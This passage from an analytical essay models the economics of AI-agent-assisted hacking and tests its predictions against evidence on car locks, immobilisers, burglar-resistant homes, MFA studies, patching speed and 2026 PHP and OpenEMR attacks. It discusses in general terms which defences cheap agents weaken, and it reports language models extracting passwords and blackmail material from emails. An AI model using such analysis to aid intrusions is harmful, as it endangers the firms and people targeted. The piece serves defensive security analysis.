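With λ at 1/23, the attacker succeeds 51% of the time if removal takes 24 hours on average and 15% of the time if it takes 4. (The 23 hours describes attacks that worked, so λ is probably too high for a typical target.)

Quick removal looks like a strong defence, but the attacker can come back. Five independent returns, each with a 15% chance, succeed at least once about 56% of the time. The economics are no more comforting. The average profit on one visit is

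(λV − c)/(λ + δ),

and δ appears only in the bottom half. Faster removal makes the profit smaller and can never make it negative. At $2 an hour and V = $300, a visit is worth about $130 to the attacker when removal takes 24 hours and about $38 when it takes 4. If returning is free, the attacker should return.

Getting back in has to cost the intruder something, and the obvious way to ensure this is to close the route they used. If removal takes 4 hours, coming back is unprofitable once finding another way in costs more than $38. If removal takes 24 hours, that figure rises to $130. A company that is slow to notice intruders therefore has to repair more thoroughly.

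The 56% is probably too high for an agent that comes back with the same AI model. It assumes that every target has a 15% chance of being breached on each attempt. But an average success rate of 15% could also mean that 15% of targets are breached every time and the rest never are, in which case five attempts succeed no more often than one. If half the targets are breached on 30% of attempts and the other half never are, five attempts succeed about 42% of the time. An AI model tends to look in the same places and miss the same things, so real results should lie somewhere between 15% and 56%. However, what an intruder learns on one visit can make the next one quicker, which can raise the success rate.

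The same reasoning applies across attackers. A hundred novices who run the same agent will tend to get into the same companies and fail to get into the same others. They then share the takings, like the criminals guessing dogs' names, so V shrinks for each of them. That doesn't help the companies they get into, but attacking is less profitable for each novice than it first appears.

### Six predictions

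In this model a defence can lower λ, set it to zero, raise c or δ, or reduce V. When c is tiny, lowering λ a little achieves almost nothing.

1. Measures that only add time or tedium should weaken. Something that turns a 10-hour job into a 60-hour one used to put the target out of a $20-an-hour attacker's reach, and it doesn't put it out of reach of a $2 agent. Waiting is especially poor protection, because a lockout that costs a person an hour may cost an agent no tokens at all.

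Very large delays still work. At ten guesses an hour, a random password of eight lower-case letters and digits takes about 140 billion hours to guess on average, and no plausible fall in the price of an attacker's effort would make that practical.

Defenders can also try to raise c again. Herley suggested phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts that waste attackers' effort. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) develops a similar idea for AI attackers, and proposes judging decoys by how much they cost the attacker for a given defence budget. Nine convincing decoys for every real target would raise the cost of a 23-hour break-in from $46 to $460, which is more than the $300 prize. This works only if the agent spends as long on a decoy as on a real target.

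2. Measures that close a route should hold, whatever effort costs. A target's λ is the sum of the rates for all the ways in. Imagine three, which take 10, 50 and 200 hours on average. Together they give an expected wait of 8 hours. Closing the quickest raises it to 40 hours, which was enough to put off the person at $20 an hour and isn't enough to put off someone with a $2 agent. Closing the next one raises it to 200 hours, and then attacking no longer pays for either. Each closed route stays closed, but a company may have to close more of them than it used to.

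Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when a defender who tests and repairs an AI system in rounds can block every possible attack. They assume that each unblocked attack has at least a chance ε of being found in every round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. With N possible attacks, the chance that any still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. For 20 attacks and a 10% chance per round, a defender needs about 60 rounds to be 95% sure of having blocked them all. If new attacks keep appearing, the defender blocks each one eventually but may never have them all blocked at once.

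Speed is the weak point here. According to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers adapt in real time, while defenders have to turn each flaw they find into a change that is safe to make on a working system. The prediction covers routes that defenders have closed, and a company can lose a great deal in the weeks before it closes one.

3. Detection that removes the intruder and closes the route should hold. Detection that does only half of this should weaken. An alert that nobody acts on leaves δ at zero, and removal that leaves the route open invites another visit at $2 an hour. A company that resets one stolen password but leaves the flawed login page online has done the second of these. Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments give a related warning, since faster repair could shorten a compromise without making one any less likely.

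4. Cues that work through fear should weaken when an agent meets them. Fear acts like an extra hourly cost, r, so a frightened person continues only while λV > c + r. On the target with λ = 1/23, an attacker has about $11 an hour left after paying for tokens, so fear worth more than $11 an hour would end the attempt if the attacker felt it. But the agent reads the warning banner, and the attacker may be asleep. Warnings that reach the person directly, such as a letter from the police, should lose much less of their force.

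5. Moving to other targets should get cheaper, so being harder than one's neighbour should protect less. The idea that criminals take the easiest target has a formal version in the "weakest target" game of Grossklags and colleagues, in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*. In that game the attacker compromises whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else alone.

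Suppose a town has 50 careless firms that each take 5 hours to break into and 50 careful ones that each take 50 hours. Breaking into any of them earns the attacker $300. A person whose labour costs $20 an hour can break into about eight careless firms in a 40-hour week, but never tries the careful ones because each would cost $1,000. Twenty copies of an AI agent that costs $2 an hour, running day and night, can work 3,360 hours a week. Breaking into all 100 firms takes 2,750 hours, and each careful firm costs only $100. The careful firms had relied on the attacker's shortage of time and the price of labour, and neither protects them now. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the same shortage on a larger scale, with more vulnerabilities than attackers had the capacity to exploit.

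Obscurity should still give some protection. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and each takes an hour to try, Herley's analysis implies that a person whose time costs $20 an hour needs a clue about 670 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. At $2 an hour, the clue need only be about 67 times as common. Such a clue is easier to find, but agents have so far been poor at choosing targets for themselves.

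6. The limit on crime should shift to steps that still need a person, chiefly getting paid. Suppose that collecting the money takes five hours of someone's time after each break-in. Then a person working 40 hours a week can collect from eight victims a week, whether the agents have broken into ten companies or a thousand. At $20 an hour, each payout also costs $100 in labour, and cheaper tokens do nothing to reduce it. Herley gives a real case from the theft of bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive a transfer and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is good for one or two transfers before the banks catch on, so recruiting mules limits the business more than stealing passwords does.

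This is the least secure of the six, because AI can do some of the work that comes before payment. Carlini and colleagues ran language models over half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. The models found more than 600 passwords with over 95% precision, while conventional tools found about 300 with just under 70%. The models also found evidence of an executive's affair that a blackmailer could use. Processing the whole collection cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models and $1.50 with the conventional tools, but the price of using language models should fall. If agents take over the sorting, the threats and the bargaining, a person may have little left to do except receive the money. Attackers who break in for revenge or notoriety don't need to be paid.

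## Have better locks reduced theft and burglary?

Locks on cars and houses provide decades of evidence on the first two predictions, because some locks only slow a thief down while others require something the thief doesn't have. This evidence is hard to interpret because many kinds of crime fell in rich countries from the 1990s, so thefts often dropped after a new lock appeared, whether or not the lock had any effect. People who buy security also tend to be those most at risk. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, note that most studies of burglar alarms find more burglary in homes that have them. The most convincing studies therefore examine cases where a government required every manufacturer or builder to fit a device from a fixed date, whether or not the buyer wanted it.

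### Steering locks

West Germany required anti-theft devices in new cars and motorcycles from July 1961, and in every car and motorcycle on the road by the end of June 1962. Manufacturers chose steering column locks. Webb reports in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* that vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% below their 1960 level. An earlier Home Office study reported a 63% fall in car theft, but its 1960 figure included motorcycles and its 1963 figure did not.

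British manufacturers agreed to fit the locks about ten years later, and only to new cars. In the Home Office's sample, new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. But thieves turned to older cars, whose risk of theft nearly doubled, and total thefts rose by 42%. Only 37% of London's cars had the lock by 1973, so thieves could still find plenty without one.

Neither country had a proper control group. Webb's closest substitute is theft from inside cars, which steering locks don't prevent. In West Germany, theft from cars rose markedly over the following decades, while theft of cars stayed much lower. Some German thieves probably switched to mopeds. Moped theft then fell after a helmet law in the 1980s, and car theft didn't rise again, perhaps because young people had lost the habit of stealing cars.

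The locks also became less effective over time. Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, credits them with cutting American vehicle theft by about a third in the 1970s, until thieves learned to force them. By one 1986 estimate, thieves used a single well-known technique in as many as 80% of thefts.

### Immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless it receives a code from the owner's key. The European Union adopted a rule in 1995 that required one in every new car from October 1998. The economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied its effect on 24 car models, using Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008. The device became standard in different models at different times, which let them estimate

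ln(theft rate) = β × immobiliser + year + age + model + year of manufacture

The last four terms control for changes that affected all cars in a given year, and for differences associated with a car's age, model or date of manufacture. A general fall in crime affects cars with and without the device, so it ends up in the "year" term and not in β.

The study estimates β at −0.72 and reports this as a 72% reduction in car theft. Because the equation uses logarithms, −0.72 means a fall of about 51%. This matches the raw figures of 3.9 thefts a year per 1,000 cars without the device and 1.9 with it.

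This still overstates the benefit if thieves moved to the older cars that serve as the comparison. Van Ours and Vollaard compared theft of cars without the device before and after protected versions of the same models went on sale. Theft of the unprotected cars rose by roughly 30%, though the estimate is imprecise. Compared with the earlier level of risk, protected cars were then about 37% safer, though van Ours and Vollaard put the figure at 46%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net fall of 40%. Preventing one theft takes 34 devices at €50 each, or €1,700. Displacement to older cars should also fade as those cars are scrapped.

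The gains depended on the kind of car. Theft fell by about half in the two cheapest classes and by perhaps 15% among executive cars, though the second estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Cheap cars parked in the street mostly attract people who want a joyride or a lift home. Professional thieves wanted expensive cars and had other ways to take them, such as stealing the keys or loading the car onto a truck.

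The device worked about as well after ten years as when it was new. A thief without the key gained little by working harder at the ignition. Around the end of that period, some thieves learned to get past the electronics, but they needed equipment and technical knowledge that casual offenders didn't have.

### Did security cause the fall in crime?

The success of immobilisers led Farrell, Tseloni, Mailley and Tilley to argue, in *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* (2011), that better security was a main cause of the fall in crime across industrialised countries. They looked for patterns that better security would produce and other causes would not. In England and Wales, thefts where the car was later recovered, a sign of joyriding, fell by about three-quarters between 1995 and 2006–07, while permanent thefts fell by just over half. In Australia the falls were 60% and 15%. A fall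 in the number of offenders wouldn't easily explain that gap, or why phone theft rose while car theft fell.

*The effectiveness of vehicle security devices*, a companion paper by Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley (2011), found that cars with central locking and an immobiliser were up to 25 times less likely to be stolen than cars with no security. This is weaker evidence than the Dutch study, because well-protected cars are also newer, and a car's age affects its risk of theft for other reasons.

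Home Office researchers doubted that immobilisers started the fall in vehicle theft. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) estimated that fewer than 5% of vehicles in England and Wales had electronic immobilisers when thefts began to fall in 1993. Thefts of unprotected cars were falling too, and so was burglary. But the researchers agreed that immobilisers worked. In all seven countries they compared, vehicle thefts fell by 34% to 46% in the five years after half of vehicles had immobilisers, although some countries reached that point in 2000 and others in 2006. They tentatively credited immobilisers with a quarter to a half of the fall in vehicle theft in England and Wales.

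Farrell replies that manufacturers fitted the devices to the most stolen models first, so a small share of cars could account for a large share of thefts. In the United States, General Motors began fitting them in 1986. Farrell compared the GM models that got them with similar models from rivals that did not. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, yearly thefts per 1,000 new cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 for the GM models and only from 4.5 to 4.3 for the rival models. A general fall in crime can't explain why thefts of the GM models fell so much more.

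Farrell concludes that the immobiliser caused the whole 80% fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. The comparison is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it shows only what happened to the protected models, and Farrell's own data show thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rising as General Motors and Ford cars became harder to steal. The claim that the fall in car theft also reduced other crime is more speculative. It depends on the idea that stealing a car is often a young offender's first crime, so that fewer easily stolen cars lead to fewer criminal careers.

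### Burglar-resistant homes

Since 1 January 1999, Dutch builders have had to use certified burglar-resistant locks, windows and doors in new homes. A home takes about two years to complete, so Vollaard and van Ours treated those finished from 2001 onwards as protected. They used surveys from 2005 to 2008 that covered 9,784 people in homes finished since 1993. Old and new homes faced the same national burglary trend in those years, so it can't explain a difference between them.

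The share of homes burgled in the previous two years was 2.15% before the change and 1.61% after it. With controls for the household, home and neighbourhood, the fall was 26%. Vandalism, which locks shouldn't affect, showed no break at 2001. The estimate becomes uncertain when the comparison covers only homes finished close to the change. For those completed between 1998 and 2003, the fall is 0.47 percentage points with a standard error of 0.52.

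Counting failed attempts, burglars targeted about the same share of older homes (4.32%) and newer homes (4.12%). But they got into about 50% of the older homes they tried and only 39% of the newer ones. If each burglar who failed had made one more independent attempt, the 39% would have become about 63%. The modest improvement in the doors made a big difference because most burglars who failed did not try again.

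Better locks on new homes don't seem to have pushed burglars towards older homes nearby. Among 57,422 people in homes built before 2001, those who lived near many new homes did not suffer more burglary. This may be because Dutch builders put up most homes in large batches, so the house next door usually had the same locks. Many burglars may also have been looking only for easy targets. According to a VoxEU article by the same researchers, police in Eindhoven reviewed a year of burglaries and found that 80% were in homes with a door or window left open.

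### Kia and Hyundai

American law never required immobilisers, and Kia and Hyundai sold many cars in the United States without them. In June 2022, according to USAFacts, videos showing how to start these cars without a key went viral on TikTok. The main video was online for less than two weeks. The crime analyst Jeff Asher found that car theft rose in 28 of 33 police areas in the second half of that year, according to NCJA, an association of American criminal justice agencies.

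Car theft had already been rising since the pandemic, so total thefts overstate the effect of the videos. In Philadelphia, thefts of most of the commonly stolen models doubled between 2019 and 2022, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported increases of more than 400% for Hyundai and 700% for Kia. Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, accounted for this by comparing thefts of the two makes with thefts of other cars. Hyundai and Kia thefts rose by more than 600% relative to the others in the 15 months after the technique spread. Total thefts rose too, so thieves were not merely switching makes.

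Canadians could watch the same videos, but Canada has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007. No Hyundai or Kia appeared on its national list of the ten most stolen models, according to Pixel Envy's *The ‘Brand Vandalism’ Is Coming From Inside the House*. Marginal Revolution's *What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023) treats the Kia and Hyundai thefts as the security hypothesis in reverse, where removing a lock brings thefts back.

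Police in a dozen cities linked the trend to a rise in arrests of juveniles. Criminologists caution that inexperienced teenagers are more likely to get caught and may therefore be overrepresented in arrest figures (Fortune, 2023).

The cars were as easy to steal in 2019 as in 2022, but far fewer people knew how. For years, owners had been protected mainly because few people knew the method, and that protection disappeared within weeks. A company loses much the same protection when a novice's agent can exploit a known vulnerability in its software. The comparison is limited because a video teaches one trick for one group of cars, and the thief must still go out and get into the car.

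Hyundai and Kia responded with a software upgrade that lets the engine start only with the owner's key or an identical copy, and added a window sticker to advertise it. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurance claims, compared cars with and without the upgrade:

| Claims | Difference for upgraded cars |
|---|---|
| All theft claims, cars upgraded by December 2023 | 53% lower |
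| Theft of the whole car, same study | 64% lower |
| All theft claims, 2025 study | 46% lower |
| Vandalism claims, 2025 study | Higher |

The first figure comes from IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, the second from Automotive Dive and the last two from HLDI (2025). Owners who take a car in for an upgrade may also park it more carefully, which may explain some of the gap. The institute suggests that the extra vandalism may come from failed thefts, which matches the pattern in the Dutch homes, where burglars kept trying but got in less often.

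Two years after the videos spread, about 60% of eligible cars had the upgrade, and some cheaper versions weren't compatible with it. ConsumerAffairs' *Car thefts down in U.S. as automakers strengthen anti-theft measures* reports that national thefts fell from a record 1.02 million in 2023 to 850,708 in 2024. They fell again to 659,880 in 2025. Used Car News' *Vehicle Thefts Fall in 2025* reports that thefts of Hyundais and Kias had fallen for three years in a row, although the Hyundai Elantra was still among the most stolen models. Police work and a weaker market for stolen parts probably contributed to the national fall.

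### Keyless cars and the contest between thieves and manufacturers

Thieves can also bypass the security on some modern cars electronically, without the owner's key. The conference paper *Vehicle immobilization revisited* describes tools sold for this purpose and insurers who refuse to cover certain models unless owners add other protection. Morgan and colleagues knew of such tools in 2016, when vehicle crime in England and Wales was about a fifth of its mid-1990s level, and asked why so few thieves used them. They suggested that there might be fewer would-be thieves, or that the price of the tools, the planning required or cameras might deter opportunists. They worried most that word of the tools might simply not have spread yet.

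The Chevrolet Camaro topped an American list of stolen vehicles in 2025. The Truth About Cars' *Auto Theft Declines, Muscle Cars Being Targeted Less Often* reports that insurance researchers suspected thieves were telling each other about a technical weakness in the car. But unlike the Kia method, many electronic thefts require special equipment, which keeps out people who act on impulse.

The criminologist Paul Ekblom described this back-and-forth in 1999 as an arms race in which each side evolves in response to the other. A new lock stops most thieves, some find a way round it, and manufacturers have to improve it. Farrell traces this sequence at General Motors, where a second immobiliser replaced the first after weaknesses came to light. A third was meant to be tamper-proof but was not, and manufacturers moved on to keys that transmit a signal. British insurers' standards went through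 six generations between 1993 and 2014. On this account, locks become less effective over time, and manufacturers stay ahead only if they can replace them faster than techniques for defeating them spread.

Physical locks have mostly stayed ahead of thieves because techniques for defeating them spread slowly and because delay makes a thief more likely to be noticed. Leicestershire PCC, the office that oversees the county's police, says some steering-wheel locks withstand five minutes of attack and are highly effective against opportunists. The delay matters because the thief spends it making noise in a street where somebody may look out of a window. The labor itself is worth only $1.67 at $20 an hour, too little to deter the theft of a car worth thousands. Diesel Car recommends these locks for keyless cars for the same reason, since thieves who use electronic methods depend on silence and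 speed.

An extra five minutes at a login page costs an AI agent's user a few cents, and it increases the risk of detection only if somebody is monitoring the page. The immobiliser relied much less on delay. A thief with no key or equipment could not have started the car even with all night to try, which is why the immobiliser kept working for ten years and why it depended so heavily on thieves not knowing a way round it.

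## Does hardening computer systems keep intruders out?

Some computer controls work like the immobiliser, which thieves couldn't defeat just by spending more time, while others only slow an attacker down. The table shows which of the most basic controls fall into each group.

| Control | Route it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Logging in with only a guessed or leaked password | Tricking the owner into approving the login, or stealing a session afterwards |
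| Taking a management page off the internet | Attacks on that page from outside | Attacks from a machine already inside the network |
| Installing a software fix | The flaw that the fix repairs | The days before the fix goes in, and flaws that nobody has repaired |
| Lockouts after failed logins | None | The same login, more slowly |

Lockouts only make attackers wait, so cheap agents should weaken them the most. Whether the other three measures remain effective depends on how easily attackers can use the routes those measures leave open.

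### Getting past the login

When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof of identity, called a login challenge. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how often attackers got past these challenges between February and May 2018. They matched Google's login records with evidence of bot activity, stolen passwords and known victims. This gave them 300,000 attempts by bots (programs that try passwords in bulk), 50,867 challenges to phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords, and 453 challenges to attackers targeting particular people.

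| Challenge | Bots blocked | Phishers blocked | Targeted attackers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code sent to the owner's phone by text | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code sent to any phone | 100% | 45% | Too few cases |
| Name the account's backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Give the account's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |

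Phishers could often answer questions about the owner, probably because they had asked the owner for the answers along with the password, but they rarely got past a challenge that needed the owner's phone. The bot figures overstate the protection, because some bots only check whether a password works and never attempt the challenge. The figures for targeted attackers are less certain than the others, with a margin of 9 points either way on the 90% and 26 points on the 79%.

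Doerfler and colleagues counted an attempt as blocked whenever the attacker failed to pass the challenge, including when the attacker skipped it or gave up. Phishers skipped 45% of the phone prompts, and targeted attackers skipped 43%. An agent might not skip any. If the skipped attempts had succeeded as often as the rest, targeted attackers would have beaten about 18% of phone prompts instead of 10%, and phishers about 2% instead of 1%. Phone prompts would therefore still block nearly all phishers if they were more persistent, but noticeably fewer targeted attackers. Some targeted attackers were already persistent, and faced up to 12 challenges before they abandoned an account.

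Microsoft's figures are more recent and cover workplace accounts. For *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues had specialists review accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. The reviewers confirmed 1,525 break-ins at accounts with multi-factor authentication and 15,195 at accounts without it. They couldn't review every account, so the researchers divided each count by the estimated share of break-ins that the review had caught. The resulting break-in rate was 0.0079% with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

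That reduction depends heavily on how the researchers scaled the counts. The estimated share was about 2.6% for accounts with multi-factor authentication and 0.2% for the others, so they scaled up the second group's count twelve times as much as the first's. The raw counts would give a reduction of about 91%.

Their second test is more convincing because every attacker in it already had the password, so the result doesn't depend on whether people with multi-factor authentication choose better passwords. It covered 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication where attackers had tried to get in using a leaked password. Multi-factor authentication kept attackers out of 98.6% of these accounts. Codes sent by text failed in 1.66% of cases, and phone apps failed in about 1%.

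An attacker with the passwords to 1,000 accounts protected by multi-factor authentication would still get into about 14. Multi-factor authentication therefore makes each break-in about 70 times as expensive. If one attempt costs ten cents, a break-in costs about $7, which is little to someone after a company's files. Much of the remaining risk seems to come from attackers deceiving account owners. Doerfler and colleagues suspected that successful phishers got victims to hand over a code or approve a prompt while the phisher was logging in. An AI agent can write and send phishing messages all day, so multi-factor authentication might stop fewer than 98.6% of break-ins by a determined attacker who uses one.

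Security keys are small devices meant to prevent phishing by checking a site's address before they respond. In Google's data, they blocked every attack on accounts that used them, but there were so few of these attacks that the margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points. Only two were targeted attacks.

Attackers can also bypass the login. After someone logs in, the site gives their browser a session token, which works as a temporary pass. Anyone who copies it can often act as that person without a password or a second proof of identity. Petri's *Amazon Discloses Sophisticated Zero-Day Attacks Targeting Cisco and Citrix Systems* describes CitrixBleed 2, a flaw in Citrix equipment that let attackers take session tokens from a device's memory. Amazon's honeypots caught attackers using it in 2025 before Citrix had released a fix, but this case doesn't show how often attackers steal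 tokens. Multi-factor authentication can't stop this kind of theft, so owners need to install the fix and cancel the sessions that were open before it.

### Why careful firms can look worse

Meyer and colleagues' first comparison, like most evidence on security controls, does not separate the effect of the control from the effects of other precautions. An administrator who requires a second proof of identity probably also removes old accounts and installs updates, so those habits may account for some of the 99.22% reduction in risk.

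Insurance figures have the same weakness. An insurer could compare claims from firms with and without a security certificate, such as Britain's government-backed Cyber Essentials. If certified firms claim less, the certificate may have made them safer, or careful firms may be more likely to apply for one. Insurers may also refuse the most careless firms, which would leave them out of the comparison.

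Other errors make good controls look useless. Firms that expect attacks buy more protection, much as households with burglar alarms often report more burglary. Firms with better monitoring also notice more break-ins. If 100 careful firms suffer 10 break-ins and notice 9, while 100 careless firms suffer 20 and notice 6, a survey would show 50% more incidents at the careful firms, although they had half as many.

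This second problem should affect claims for ransom payments less, because careful and careless firms alike notice a ransom demand, while stolen files may go unnoticed for years. A fall in ransom claims after certification would therefore be better evidence than a fall in reported incidents, though it still wouldn't show that the certificate caused the fall.

Google's study avoids much of the detection problem because its researchers looked for attackers' activity themselves instead of relying on victims' reports. To keep differences between careful and careless firms from distorting the results, researchers would need something like the Dutch building rule for new homes, such as a security rule that applies to every firm of a given type from a fixed date.

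### Machines that anyone can reach

Taking a system off the public internet is a different kind of protection, because outsiders can no longer connect to it. Many companies have pages for managing their firewalls, servers or patient records that only a few staff need. If those staff connect through a private network instead, an outsider's agent can't reach the pages, however much the attacker spends on tokens. The private network then becomes a target itself, so it needs its own security fixes and a second proof of identity at login.

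Attackers can quickly find the pages that stay public. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR after the security firm VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the software on 8 November 2026. VulnCheck set up unpatched copies in seven countries as honeypots (decoys that record attacks), and the first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days, the honeypots recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. Attackers stole database passwords and installed programs that would let them back in.

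Twelve addresses may mean twelve attackers or fewer, which fits the idea that a few people can now cover a great many targets. Nothing shows whether they used AI agents, and scripts could have done the same. VulnCheck had no hidden copies to compare with the public ones, so the figures don't show how many break-ins a clinic would avoid by taking its records system off the internet. Doing so should still prevent nearly all outside attacks on that page.

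Sanabria, a security practitioner, applied the same reasoning to a flaw that affected both websites and office equipment such as routers and storage devices. Sanabria advised fixing public websites first and treating the other equipment as low risk as long as strangers couldn't reach it. That is sensible when time is short, but it gives less protection once an agent has entered by another route, since AISI found in tests that agents were much better at moving through a network than they had been a year earlier.

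### Fixing flaws faster than attackers use them

The number of software flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). A CVE is the public identifier given to a published flaw. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives VulnCheck's total on 13 November as 100,222 and a rival count the next morning as 97,664. The rival count for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search code for flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

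The total number of flaws has doubled while the share that attackers exploit has held steady, so they are exploiting twice as many, roughly 1,400 in 2026 compared with 670 the year before. Other counts are lower. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Google's list is clearly much stricter than VulnCheck's, but both are growing.

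Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately doesn't divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number of published flaws without giving attackers anything new. The 1.4% could therefore stay level while attackers became more active. Flaws found with AI don't seem to be more dangerous than others so far. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used about 1% of them.

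The low share may reflect attackers' limits more than the nature of the flaws. Turning a published flaw into a working attack used to take skilled labour. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which shows them what the fix repaired. A company that delays an update is then easier to attack than it was before the update came out.

Suppose a firm installs updates once a month, so a new fix waits 0 to 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to build a working attack, the firm is exposed for an average of 1.7 days per flaw. If they need one day, it is exposed for 14 days, about eight times as long. Weekly updates would cut the 14 days to 2.6. These figures are illustrative, but the attackers of OpenEMR did need about a day.

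Nobody can install 100,000 fixes within a day, and few firms run more than a small part of the affected software. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) gives the strictest deadline as three days, for flaws in exposed systems that attackers are already exploiting, can exploit automatically, and can use to take full control. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until early December. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*, CISA cited AI's effect on both the number of flaws and the time available to fix them.

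The rule focuses on closing the routes that attackers use most, which is about right when they attack in bulk. Two of its tests are less reliable than they look. Whether someone can exploit a flaw automatically depends on the tools available, and an agent can automate work that a script can't. An official list of exploited flaws can also lag behind the attacks. Nearly four weeks after the attacks on OpenEMR began, Baines found none of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

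Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock's data showed attackers trying CitrixBleed 2 and flaws from 2017, 2018 and 2019 on honeypots. Trying an old flaw takes almost no effort, so it is worthwhile even if only a few neglected machines are still vulnerable.

### More flaws than people to fix them

A firm can't install a fix until somebody has written it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had been added since September.

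The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is real, but those numbers exaggerate it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that no outsider has reviewed most of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 to the software's maintainers, and 217 of those, about 4%, had confirmed fixes. By the end of November, confirmed fixes had risen to 629, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

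Even at 12%, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported remained open or unconfirmed. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they have to sort good reports from bad before repairing anything. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaw anyway. But if a project can't repair a serious flaw in 30 days, publication would give every attacker the details while the software is still vulnerable.

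### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, had a security release that addressed two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer noticed a weakness in how PHP manages memory. Nobody had a way to exploit it at the time. Each possible repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

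On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP with AI help, reported a way for a stranger to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The fault hadn't changed in two years, but people now had better tools for finding a way to exploit it. When two teams report the same fault on the same day, an attacker with comparable tools may soon find it too.

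Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first known attempts to exploit the PHP flaws called PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. Mass activity began soon after the release, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked. Those questions alone would have caused many firms to miss a three-day deadline.

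The expected wave of break-ins didn't come. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that this was because the biggest web hosts got fixes early, which protected a large share of sites before the public announcement, and because the flaws were hard to exploit. In the second week, Sanabria knew of successful attacks on honeypots but no real breaches, and thought none of the public attack code worked. Calif and another firm had working code but kept it private.

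The OpenEMR attackers needed one day and used kinds of flaws that security testers have known for decades. The PHP flaws were harder to exploit, and two weeks of worldwide attention produced no working public tool. That suggests attackers' lack of skill can still protect a large part of the internet for a while, even when a flaw is widely known. But Kia and Hyundai owners had the same kind of protection before videos showed how to steal their cars, and Sanabria expected someone to reproduce the PHP attack eventually.

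Firms that had installed the October fixes soon had to update again. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that a November release fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. An update keeps intruders from using a flaw only if the fix is complete, and hurried fixes are less likely to be complete.

### Defenders can be persistent too

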